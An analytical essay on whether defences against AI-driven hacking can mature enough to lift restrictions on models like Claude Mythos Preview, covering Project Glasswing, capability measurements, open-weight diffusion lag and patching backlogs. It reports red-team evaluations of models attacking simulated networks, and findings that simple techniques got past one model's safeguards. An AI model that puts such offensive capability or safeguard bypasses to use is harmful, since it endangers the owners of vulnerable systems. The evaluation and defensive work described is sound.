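# Whether defences can ever be mature enough to lift restrictions on advancing AI

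## Restricting AI capabilities until defences are ready

On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but declined to put it on general sale because it could find and exploit zero-days, flaws unknown to the people who could fix them, in every major operating system and web browser. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) lists eleven outside partners that received the model, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model produced 181 working exploits for flaws in Firefox, in a test that left out some of the browser's protections. Anthropic's previous best model had produced two in several hundred attempts.

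Anthropic said the restriction was meant to give defenders a head start. Partners would find and repair flaws in the most important systems before other developers' models reached the same level, which the company thought would happen soon. Fortune (2026) reported that partners would also share what they learned with the rest of the industry. Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, support the plan by pointing to fuzzers, tools that bombard a program with random input until it crashes. When programmers first deployed fuzzers at scale, some people feared that attackers would benefit most. Attackers did benefit, but fuzzers are now a standard defensive tool. The team expects the same of language models in the long run, after a transition it calls "fraught", which is the period the restriction is meant to cover.

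In a restrict-then-relax strategy, a developer or government limits access to a dangerous AI capability until defences against it are ready, then widens access. Defences are ready, or mature, when wider access would no longer cause unacceptable harm. The general public has to wait because a developer cannot easily tell the few attackers among its customers from everyone else, but defenders whose work protects many other people get early access. OpenAI uses a variant of this strategy for its GPT-5.4-Cyber model, giving tiered access to a broader range of vetted defenders.

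It is much less clear what ends the restriction, as the Anthropic case shows. Although the delay is meant to help society's defences, the company tied its end to safeguards on the model. It wrote that it eventually wanted to offer models of this class to all its users, but first needed safeguards able to detect and block their most dangerous outputs. That condition could be met while hospitals and power companies remained as exposed as before, and repairing all the world's vulnerable software would not by itself meet it. Anthropic still gave missing safeguards as its reason for waiting when it added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026).

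The choice of early recipients also drew criticism. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Schneier and David Lie thought it sensible to let the largest vendors patch first. But they objected that Anthropic, a private company, was deciding alone which parts of critical infrastructure to defend first, and that outsiders could not check its claims because it had not published how often the model raised false alarms. They also pointed to industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banking software, which the fifty companies with early access do not adequately cover. Language models know these systems less well than they know browsers and Linux, but an attacker with expertise in one of those fields could supply the knowledge the model lacks.

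### Why the delay is temporary

The argument for treating such a restriction as a delay predates Mythos Preview. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a novel pathogen, that some people would try, and that societies cannot now reliably stop them. But she thinks many people are probably wrong to conclude that governments must therefore keep dangerous models out of circulation for good, and her reason is cost.

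Although training the best model becomes more expensive each year, matching performance that somebody has already reached becomes cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example. By one estimate, OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later the firm Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

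Toner therefore distinguishes between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever the most capable systems are at a given time. Few organisations can build those systems, and they need huge computing clusters, so a government has a realistic chance of keeping track of them. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack the power grid. More people can reach that level every year, so a regime that tries to stop them must watch a growing number of people and becomes less effective over time. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking, until anyone with a large enough plot of land comes under suspicion because of the traces in the soil.

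Misuse by terrorists or criminals is a fixed-capability problem, because an attacker needs only a model good enough for the attack. Toner considers the reply that the frontier still matters, since defenders with the newest model could beat attackers with an older one. She grants that this can work to some extent in some cases. Somebody must still turn the newest model into working defences and install them, which takes time.

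She calls that time the adaptation buffer. It runs from the first clear view of a capability at the frontier to its wide availability. During it, people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Her examples for cybersecurity include training the people who operate infrastructure and building frontier capabilities into widely used defensive software before attackers get them. For biology, she lists screening of DNA orders, broad-spectrum vaccines and antivirals, stockpiles of protective equipment and better detection of outbreaks. She offers these as a sketch and says she is not an expert in either field.

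Toner favours lengthening the buffer at both ends. Limited restrictions extend it by delaying the date at which a capability becomes widely available. She approves of developers keeping their newest models private, with openly available equivalents following months or years later, as was normal when she wrote. Better forecasting starts the buffer earlier, and trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons contribute to that forecasting. Based on OpenAI's own warnings, Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer for novices creating known pathogens had already begun.

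She does not promise that the buffer will be long enough. A new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, or infrastructure repairs might be too slow. She writes that she would not much like society's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years. She also confines the argument to misuse, and is far less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control. She argues only that effort spent on using the buffer does more good than effort spent on clamping down indefinitely.

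### What defenders do with the time

Bernardi and colleagues provide terms for the work done during the buffer. They trace harm from AI along a chain in which someone develops a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Capability-modifying interventions act on the first two links by changing which capabilities exist and who can access them. Adaptation leaves the spread of a capability unchanged and reduces the damage that follows.

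Adaptive interventions come in three kinds, according to where they break the chain. For an attack on a power grid:

- Avoidance makes the attack harder or more costly to attempt, for instance through international agreements to prosecute attackers.
- Defence lowers the chance that an attempted attack succeeds, for instance by finding and patching flaws.
- Remedy limits the damage once an attack has succeeded, through backup power for hospitals, say, or drills for restarting the grid.

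In these terms, restrict-then-relax uses a capability-modifying intervention to give society time to adapt. Bernardi and colleagues recommend doing this by having companies release frontier systems in stages. Project Glasswing withholds access while strengthening defences, mostly by repairing software. Under the framework, however, readiness depends on more than patching. If attackers could seldom do lasting damage, a country might tolerate a dangerous model despite having many unpatched systems. Good patching might not be enough for a country with no means of recovery.

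Restricting AI capabilities does not by itself prepare defences. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, compare managed access to a lockdown during an epidemic, which helps only if a vaccine and a way out follow. They cite China's "zero Covid" policy as a warning. The restrictions held for about two years, but China's vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones and many elderly people had not taken them, so a wave of deaths followed when the policy ended. To avoid a similar outcome in software, Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which defenders need help most, pay for turning raw models into tools that a water utility can run, and send engineers to install them. Hospitals, utilities and ports are the hard cases, because they hold sensitive data or run vital systems and have long underinvested in security. Restricted access also delays the benefits of new models, makes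 developers' claims harder to verify, and divides those who have the technology from those who do not.

### The case for never relaxing

Toner was replying partly to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which argues for lasting nonproliferation. It proposes that states keep weaponisable AI from terrorists and small rogue states, much as the great powers keep fissile material from them. States would track advanced AI chips and stop smugglers, guard the weights of dangerous models (the numerical parameters produced by training, which let anyone who has them run and alter the model), and have safeguards built into models the public can use. Vetted researchers could still get access to dangerous capabilities after identity checks.

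Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread widely where it favours defenders, but they hold that biology and critical infrastructure favour attackers. A cure takes far longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread, and many viruses still have no cure. Infrastructure suffers from what they call patch lag: operators leave software unrepaired for years or decades because the system cannot stop running, the company that wrote the software has closed, or other equipment depends on the old version. Defenders must close every flaw because an attacker needs only one. Hendrycks and colleagues add that nobody can recall an open-weight model once its developer has published the weights.

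Hendrycks and colleagues make an exception for software that is updated frequently, such as the Chrome browser. Several of Glasswing's launch partners make software of that kind, so success with it would do little to answer Hendrycks and colleagues' argument, which concerns systems that are repaired late or never. Schneier and Lie also worry about those systems.

Toner argues that denying access will fail as costs fall, while Hendrycks and colleagues argue that defences will lag behind. Both can be true, in which case access will spread whether or not anyone is ready. Toner admits this possibility when she writes of buffers too short to prevent catastrophic attacks. The case for restricting access first and relaxing later requires denial to last at least as long as preparation takes, which neither argument establishes.

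### Ready against what

Whether defences are ready depends on what they must defend against, which the strategy's advocates seldom specify. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that the same capability can be above or below the threshold of acceptable risk, depending on how resilient society is when the model is released. The capabilities that society must withstand may also change while it prepares.

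Suppose that over eighteen months Glasswing's partners, and everyone who depends on them, fix every serious flaw that Mythos Preview can find. The defences are then ready for that model, and they stay ready as long as new code brings no new flaws and nobody finds a better way of using the model. They may not be ready for the newest model, because a stronger system could find flaws that Mythos Preview missed. Whether they are ready for actual attackers depends on how far capable models have spread in the meantime. The defences are more than enough if attackers have only weaker tools, but they fall short if attackers have something stronger, and continuing to withhold Mythos Preview then protects very little.

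The first of these standards is an absolute threshold, which does not depend on the newest model or on attackers' current tools. The other two are relative thresholds, which compare defences with something that changes. Under a relative threshold, defenders have to keep up with those changes rather than complete a finite task. Bernardi and colleagues lean towards this view. They define resilience as the capacity to keep repeating a cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring whether it worked. By that definition, a society could be well defended against this year's models but poorly prepared for next year's. Measurement is also at an early stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts at resilience as uneven and largely untested.

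It can also be unclear whether ending restrictions means releasing a particular model or no longer restricting new models at all. If developers release each model after a year's wait, but are always withholding a more capable one, the public eventually gets every model but never has the newest. Developers can truthfully call this rolling restriction temporary because the wait for each model ends, while critics can truthfully call it permanent because some model is always being withheld.

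Toner's position shows how easily the two questions merge. She rejects indefinite nonproliferation but welcomes a lag between private frontier models and their open equivalents, and she sets no date for it to end. Anthropic's access rules have moved the same way. On 6 October 2026, the company opened tiers of vetted access to its advanced cyber capabilities, and these tiers also cover "new models moving forward".

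The practice of restricting new models could end only if defences held against models that do not yet exist, or if restriction stopped denying attackers anything they want. Carlini and colleagues hope for the first. They expect defence to dominate in the long run, with models removing bugs before new code ships, and they note that there are only so many classes of vulnerability. If dangerous flaws are limited in this way, each stronger model should eventually find less to exploit. But they see no sign that models' skill at finding and exploiting flaws is levelling off, and having a limited number of classes does not limit how many instances of each the world's software contains.

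## How fast attacking capabilities grow and spread

Whether a restriction gives defenders enough time depends on how much the best restricted model can do and how much anyone can do with a model that no developer controls. The first rises with each release, and the second rises some months later. This delay, called the diffusion lag, is the time from a capability's first appearance in a frontier model to its appearance in models without access control. Government testers in Britain and the United States have measured both levels of capability in cybersecurity.

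### Measuring the frontier

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested frontier models since 2023, expresses cyber skill as a time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes AISI's method, which uses a suite of self-contained tasks, such as taking a program apart to see how it works or breaking into a web application. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and uses experts' estimates for the rest. Each model then attempts the tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per task. From the results, AISI calculates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.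 AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date to find how long the horizon takes to double.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In the data from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the horizon at a 50% success rate rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025. By February 2026 AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting only from late 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Leaving out the earlier years may explain part of the difference. The horizon nearly triples in a year at the first rate and grows almost sixfold at the second. Removing any single model from the data keeps the later estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

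Two models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks were not hard enough to show where either model starts to fail. The longest task takes an expert twelve hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and did the same on the sixth when AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The limit therefore keeps models comparable over time, but it understates what an attacker could do by spending more on tokens.

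A second set of measurements suggests how large that understatement may be. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts to estimate horizons at a 50% success rate. It found that horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. With two million tokens, the best models of early 2026 could do tasks that take an expert about three hours, compared with 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019. When Lyptus gave one of those models, GPT-5.3 Codex, ten million tokens, its horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. The extra tokens alone raised the horizon by as much as about ten months of progress would at the rate since 2024.

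The recent estimates differ by a month, which is a small gap given that the two groups used different tasks and success rates. AISI also calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering, using data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. All three doubling times are under half a year.

### Growth in jumps

A doubling time describes steady growth, but a particular skill can appear almost at once. The clearest case is the Firefox test from the launch of Mythos Preview, which was announced two months after Claude Opus 4.6 came out. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine, which Mozilla then patched, and Carlini and colleagues asked each model only to turn those flaws into exploits. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits, while Mythos Preview produced 181. In 29 more cases, Mythos Preview gained control of a processor register, an important step towards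 an exploit.

The same team ran the models against about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash they could cause on a scale of one to five. Opus 4.6 got no higher than level three, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached level five, complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this. Only a month before the launch, the company had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

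*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes between performance and capabilities, which helps to explain such jumps. It defines performance as a direct measure, such as a model's error on test data, that improves continuously. A capability is a problem the model can solve in the real world, and it may emerge abruptly. Exploits illustrate how steady gains in performance can produce a sudden gain in capability, because many exploits require a chain of steps that must all work. If a chain has ten steps, a model that gets each one right 60% of the time completes it in fewer than one attempt in a hundred. At 95% per step, the model completes it in about 60 attempts out of a hundred.

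Broader measures show a smaller jump. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. That is still a large part of any preparation period. Toner's adaptation buffer could hardly have begun earlier in this case, because anyone judging by Opus 4.6's exploits would have seen almost nothing to prepare for.

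### Attacks on whole networks

Separate tasks leave out much of what an intruder has to do, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. A later version succeeded in six of ten attempts and completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

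Those networks were small and weakly defended, and their designers had planted a route through them. AISI then spent five months building a harder one, called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted route. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

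The models started without a login for the network and had to recover the password hash of the administrator account in its research division. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes them forming hypotheses about the hardened services, running experiments and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

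Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI ran the models without the safeguards that public users face. A mistake in the router's configuration let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. One of Windows' main protections for stored passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation. Most importantly, nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them, although the network's machines had automated protection. An attack lasting between 15 and 43 hours would give a competent security team time to notice. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. He also noted that the simulated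 network may be more secure than many real ones. The lack of defenders may also be realistic for a hospital or water utility with no round-the-clock security staff.

### What anyone can download

The second measurement is how far open-weight models trail closed ones. AISI finds earlier closed models with similar results and counts the months between release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 tasks, with five attempts at each and the usual limit of 2.5 million tokens. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both four months older. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

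Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, and GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. In July 2026, AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It gives less weight to the upper end of the new estimate because it has few cyber ranges and many short tasks. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used different benchmarks and also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6.

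These capabilities also cost less to use by the time they reach open models. At advertised prices, a full run on the cyber range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. The comparison is fairer on tasks that both models in a pair always solve. On those, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with a fixed budget can therefore attempt many more targets once an open equivalent exists.

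GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before the jump of April 2026, but AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat that jump. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, provided an early test in July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, a benchmark built on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It scores how far a model gets from causing a crash to the final stage, running arbitrary code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. They reached the final stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 reached it on none.

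The gap was narrower on The Last Ones. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The lag varies too much by skill for a single figure to describe it well. Open models were furthest behind in exploit development, the skill in which Mythos Preview had advanced most.

The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, could explain the difference. An American official had accused Moonshot AI of distilling one of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive requests, so the outputs would contain few exploits to learn from. This explanation is conjecture, and the accusation is disputed. If the explanation is correct, though, restricting a model's dangerous answers both denies a capability to that model's users and delays its spread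 to other models.

Any such delay was short. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back its weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai released the weights that month, less than five months after Project Glasswing launched. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could in April. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's simulated tests.

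Fasano and colleagues write for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but researchers at Epoch AI found a similar ability in their own experiments. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built attacks on six recent versions of the browser, using about $1,000 of computing. Working from a published fix is easier than discovering a flaw, because the fix shows where the flaw is.

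GLM-5.3 still appears to trail Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that it scores where closed models stood six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's combined cyber index. Counting back from August gives January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared. But an open model can become able to build exploits, and so useful to attackers, well before it matches the frontier model that first showed that ability, so a defender who treats benchmark parity as the start of the threat would be too late.

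The lag also overstates the time available if attackers can misuse closed models directly. By July, four publicly released closed models had solved The Last Ones in tests with their safeguards disabled. Ordinary customers would have to get past those safeguards to use this capability. AISI found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested for its trends report, though the effort needed to exploit them varied widely. Experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as those of a model released six months earlier.

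### Why capabilities spread while the frontier advances

Pilz and colleagues explain why the two curves tend to rise together. In their model, the performance *p* that a developer can achieve depends on its spending on computation for training, *i*:

*p* = *f*ₜ(*i*)

The function *f*ₜ stands for compute efficiency at time *t*, which combines the price of chips with the efficiency of training algorithms. Both improve over time, so the same spending *i* buys more performance later: *f*ₜ₊₁(*i*) > *f*ₜ(*i*).

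This has two consequences. The first, the access effect, is that a fixed level of performance costs less over time. Toner's argument rests on this effect. For example, training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The second, the performance effect, is that a fixed amount of spending buys better performance. This also benefits the richest developers, who tend to increase their spending faster than others. Small developers can therefore reach last year's capabilities while large ones continue to discover new ones.

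Lyptus found that open models were 5.7 months behind closed ones, and that the length of the tasks that models could handle had recently been doubling every 5.7 months. Open models could therefore handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model could at the same time. If the lag and the growth rate stayed the same, that ratio would hold while both kinds of model handled increasingly long tasks.

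A performance ceiling would change this. Pilz and colleagues point out that programs for reading handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader in that field gains almost nothing from more spending and everyone else catches up. If hacking had a similar ceiling, restricted models would end up only slightly better at it than open ones, and defenders would eventually face attacking capabilities that had stopped improving. But AISI said in December 2026 that there was "currently no evidence" that the acceleration would slow, as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

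The model describes who can afford to train a system, but attackers seldom need to train one, because they can use any system whose weights have been published. Their lag therefore depends on how far the best-funded open-weight developer is behind the frontier and on when it decides to publish, as with Z.ai's two-week delay. A policy change at one or two companies could lengthen or shorten the lag much faster than changes in computing costs could.

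### Capability, attacks and the contrast with biology

None of these tests measures how many attacks happen. An attacker still has to choose a target, avoid being caught and profit from the intrusion, so an increase in a model's time horizon need not produce an equal increase in successful crimes. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but such cases do not show how many attacks would have failed without AI, or whether the attackers used a frontier model or an older one.

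The gap between a test score and a real attack is wider in biology. By 2025 the best models answered open-ended biology questions much better than people with doctorates in the subject. AISI also asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing feasible instructions as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). But the models still struggled to design a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish, and somebody has to carry out the instructions by hand.

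A randomised trial of that practical stage, published in February 2026 with 153 participants, tested whether models from mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory work. It found no significant difference on its main outcome. A trial of that size could miss a modest benefit, and it did not test models released since then. But it shows that a large advantage in written tests need not lead to a comparable advantage in the laboratory. In the cyber ranges, by contrast, the model carried out the whole attack itself.

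Biological knowledge in models seems to spread about as quickly as hacking skill. The safety non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both biology and cyber tasks, and the model refused none of the dual-use biology tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. If novices still can't turn such help into a working pathogen, the obstacle is the laboratory work rather than access to a capable model.

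## How fast defences improve

AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking skill. Whether that delay is long enough depends on readiness time, the time defenders need to make defences hold against a capability once they can study it. In cybersecurity, defenders spend much of that time repairing software. Someone must find a flaw, check that it is real, report it, write and release a patch, and install it on every affected machine. Project Glasswing has an unusually detailed record of the early steps because Anthropic publishes running totals for the open-source software it scans (software whose code anyone can read and reuse).

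Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit that forges certificates, which would let an attacker run a fake bank website that looks genuine. The library's maintainers have since patched the flaw. But manufacturers build libraries like this into their own products, so a device stays vulnerable until its maker ships an update and its owner installs it.

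### Finding and checking

AI has shortened the first step more than any other. Anthropic's update of 22 May 2026 reported that about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their software after one month. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (Apache Software Foundation, 2026) describes how the foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, scanned 230 code repositories in three days in August with a later model, Claude Mythos 5.

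At this stage, the model's findings are unverified. For its own scans of open-source code, Anthropic pays six security firms to reproduce each flaw, reassess its severity, check for existing fixes and write a report. This takes skilled human work, and most findings have not yet been through it. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 candidate flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. The firms, with some help from Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of those rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real and that 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

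Apache reduced the work of checking scan findings by having 75 of its project committees write threat models before the scans. A threat model describes what a program is supposed to protect and which risks its developers have already accepted. Scans that used one cost about a fifth less and produced fewer findings that a maintainer would dismiss as outside the program's purpose.

The table compares the total numbers of reports and patches, for flaws of every severity, in May and on 2 November. The May counts come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November counts come from Anthropic (2026). The last column shows the average weekly increase over the roughly 23 weeks between them.

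| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Average increase per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 | about 640 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | about 150 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | about 23 |

The rates are approximate because the November figures include other Claude models and exclude duplicate reports. Even so, the model was producing more than 25 candidates for every patch maintainers released. The security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the November candidates and confirmed 6,009.

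### Reporting and writing the patch

Whoever finds a software flaw customarily tells the maintainers privately and publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a high or critical flaw found by Mythos Preview. That is fast enough for one flaw, but the reports arrive in bulk, and many maintainers are volunteers who were already dealing with many poor AI-written reports. Some asked Anthropic to report more slowly so that they had time to design patches.

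In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most of the 90-day window had not yet passed, its count missed fixes that maintainers had released without announcing them, and its reports were adding to an overloaded system. The first reason no longer applies, because by late August 90 days had passed for all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches recorded in November were for those flaws, about 60% of them would still have had no recorded patch. The true share may be slightly lower, because some of the reports were duplicates.

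By November, nearly 4,500 reported flaws had no recorded patch. At 23 patches a week, maintainers would need almost four years to clear them, although each patch takes only two weeks. The calculation overstates the danger, because many reports describe problems too small to need a security patch.

Maintainers can have to sort through many reports to find a few real vulnerabilities, as happened with curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service that scans a project at its maintainers' request and leaves them to sort the results. On 5 November it sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs at all. The last was mistaken, and its proposed change would have created the vulnerability it warned of.

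Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, still thought the reports were of high quality, because 41 of them identified real problems. But they created a lot of work, because only a few of the suggested patches were almost exactly right. More often, somebody had to read an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when he published his account. He wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. Years of testing may have left curl with fewer serious flaws than most software, so a higher share of the bugs found in other projects could be dangerous.

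Companies patch their own code much faster than open-source projects do. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool for business customers, companies used it with the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 700 a week. That is about thirty times the open-source rate. Mozilla likewise found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic says the difference is largely because a company can tell its own programmers to fix a flaw, whereas a flaw in open-source code must first be reported privately to volunteers. The comparison is limited because Anthropic did not say how serious the 2,100 flaws were or how many companies were fixing them.

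If staffing explains most of the gap, money could narrow it. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other technology companies to help maintainers sort incoming reports and fix the flaws, according to the Atlantic Council. Drafted patches also help. Apache's scans attached one to each finding, and a separate review had checked it, but each project's volunteers still assess the finding and fix the flaw on their own schedule.

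Maintainers will soon have less time to fix flaws before the details become public. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts the deadline from 90 days to 30 for critical and high-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, and Anthropic will try to agree on a manageable pace before it sends a project a large batch. Thirty days is twice the average patching time, but it may still be too short for a volunteer with dozens of open reports. Attackers can also read the details once they are public.

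### The dispute over Glasswing's figures

Outsiders have had trouble checking these numbers. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), Schneier welcomed the discoveries but found it strange that so few had led to patches. He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. In testing, its clearest leads were in exploiting flaws rather than finding them.

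Anthropic had already started a public ledger of its findings when Schneier wrote, but did not update it until late August. Each entry starts as a hash, a short code computed from the full description of a finding. Anthropic publishes the description once the disclosure window closes, and anyone can then recompute the hash to check that the text is unchanged. The hash does not prove when Anthropic made the finding, because the dates come from the company's own records. Outsiders also cannot use the hash to judge a finding that is still secret.

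Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, compared the updated ledger with Anthropic's headline figures in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Of 26,153 claimed findings, 2,736 had reached the ledger and only 202 were marked as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches on the same date. The gap had widened by November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports Garrity's later count of 217 fixed entries, when the dashboard showed 629 patches. Over those two months, the dashboard had added 208 patches and the ledger 15 fixes.

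Anthropic has not explained the mismatch in its published notes. In the November figures, the ledger lists 5,083 findings as reported or fixed, excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries, and the dashboard counts 5,087 reports. The two records therefore nearly match on the number of flaws reported to maintainers but differ on the number fixed. Perhaps the ledger keeps listing a patched flaw as reported until its disclosure window closes. If so, the 629 patches could be genuine, but the public could not yet verify about two thirds of them.

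Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that more than nine in ten reviewed findings were real, because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) partly addresses this doubt by explaining that a finding counts as real if a security firm confirms the bug, even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainer does not intend to fix it. The rate therefore shows that the model seldom reports bugs that do not exist, but not how many of the bugs are new or worth fixing.

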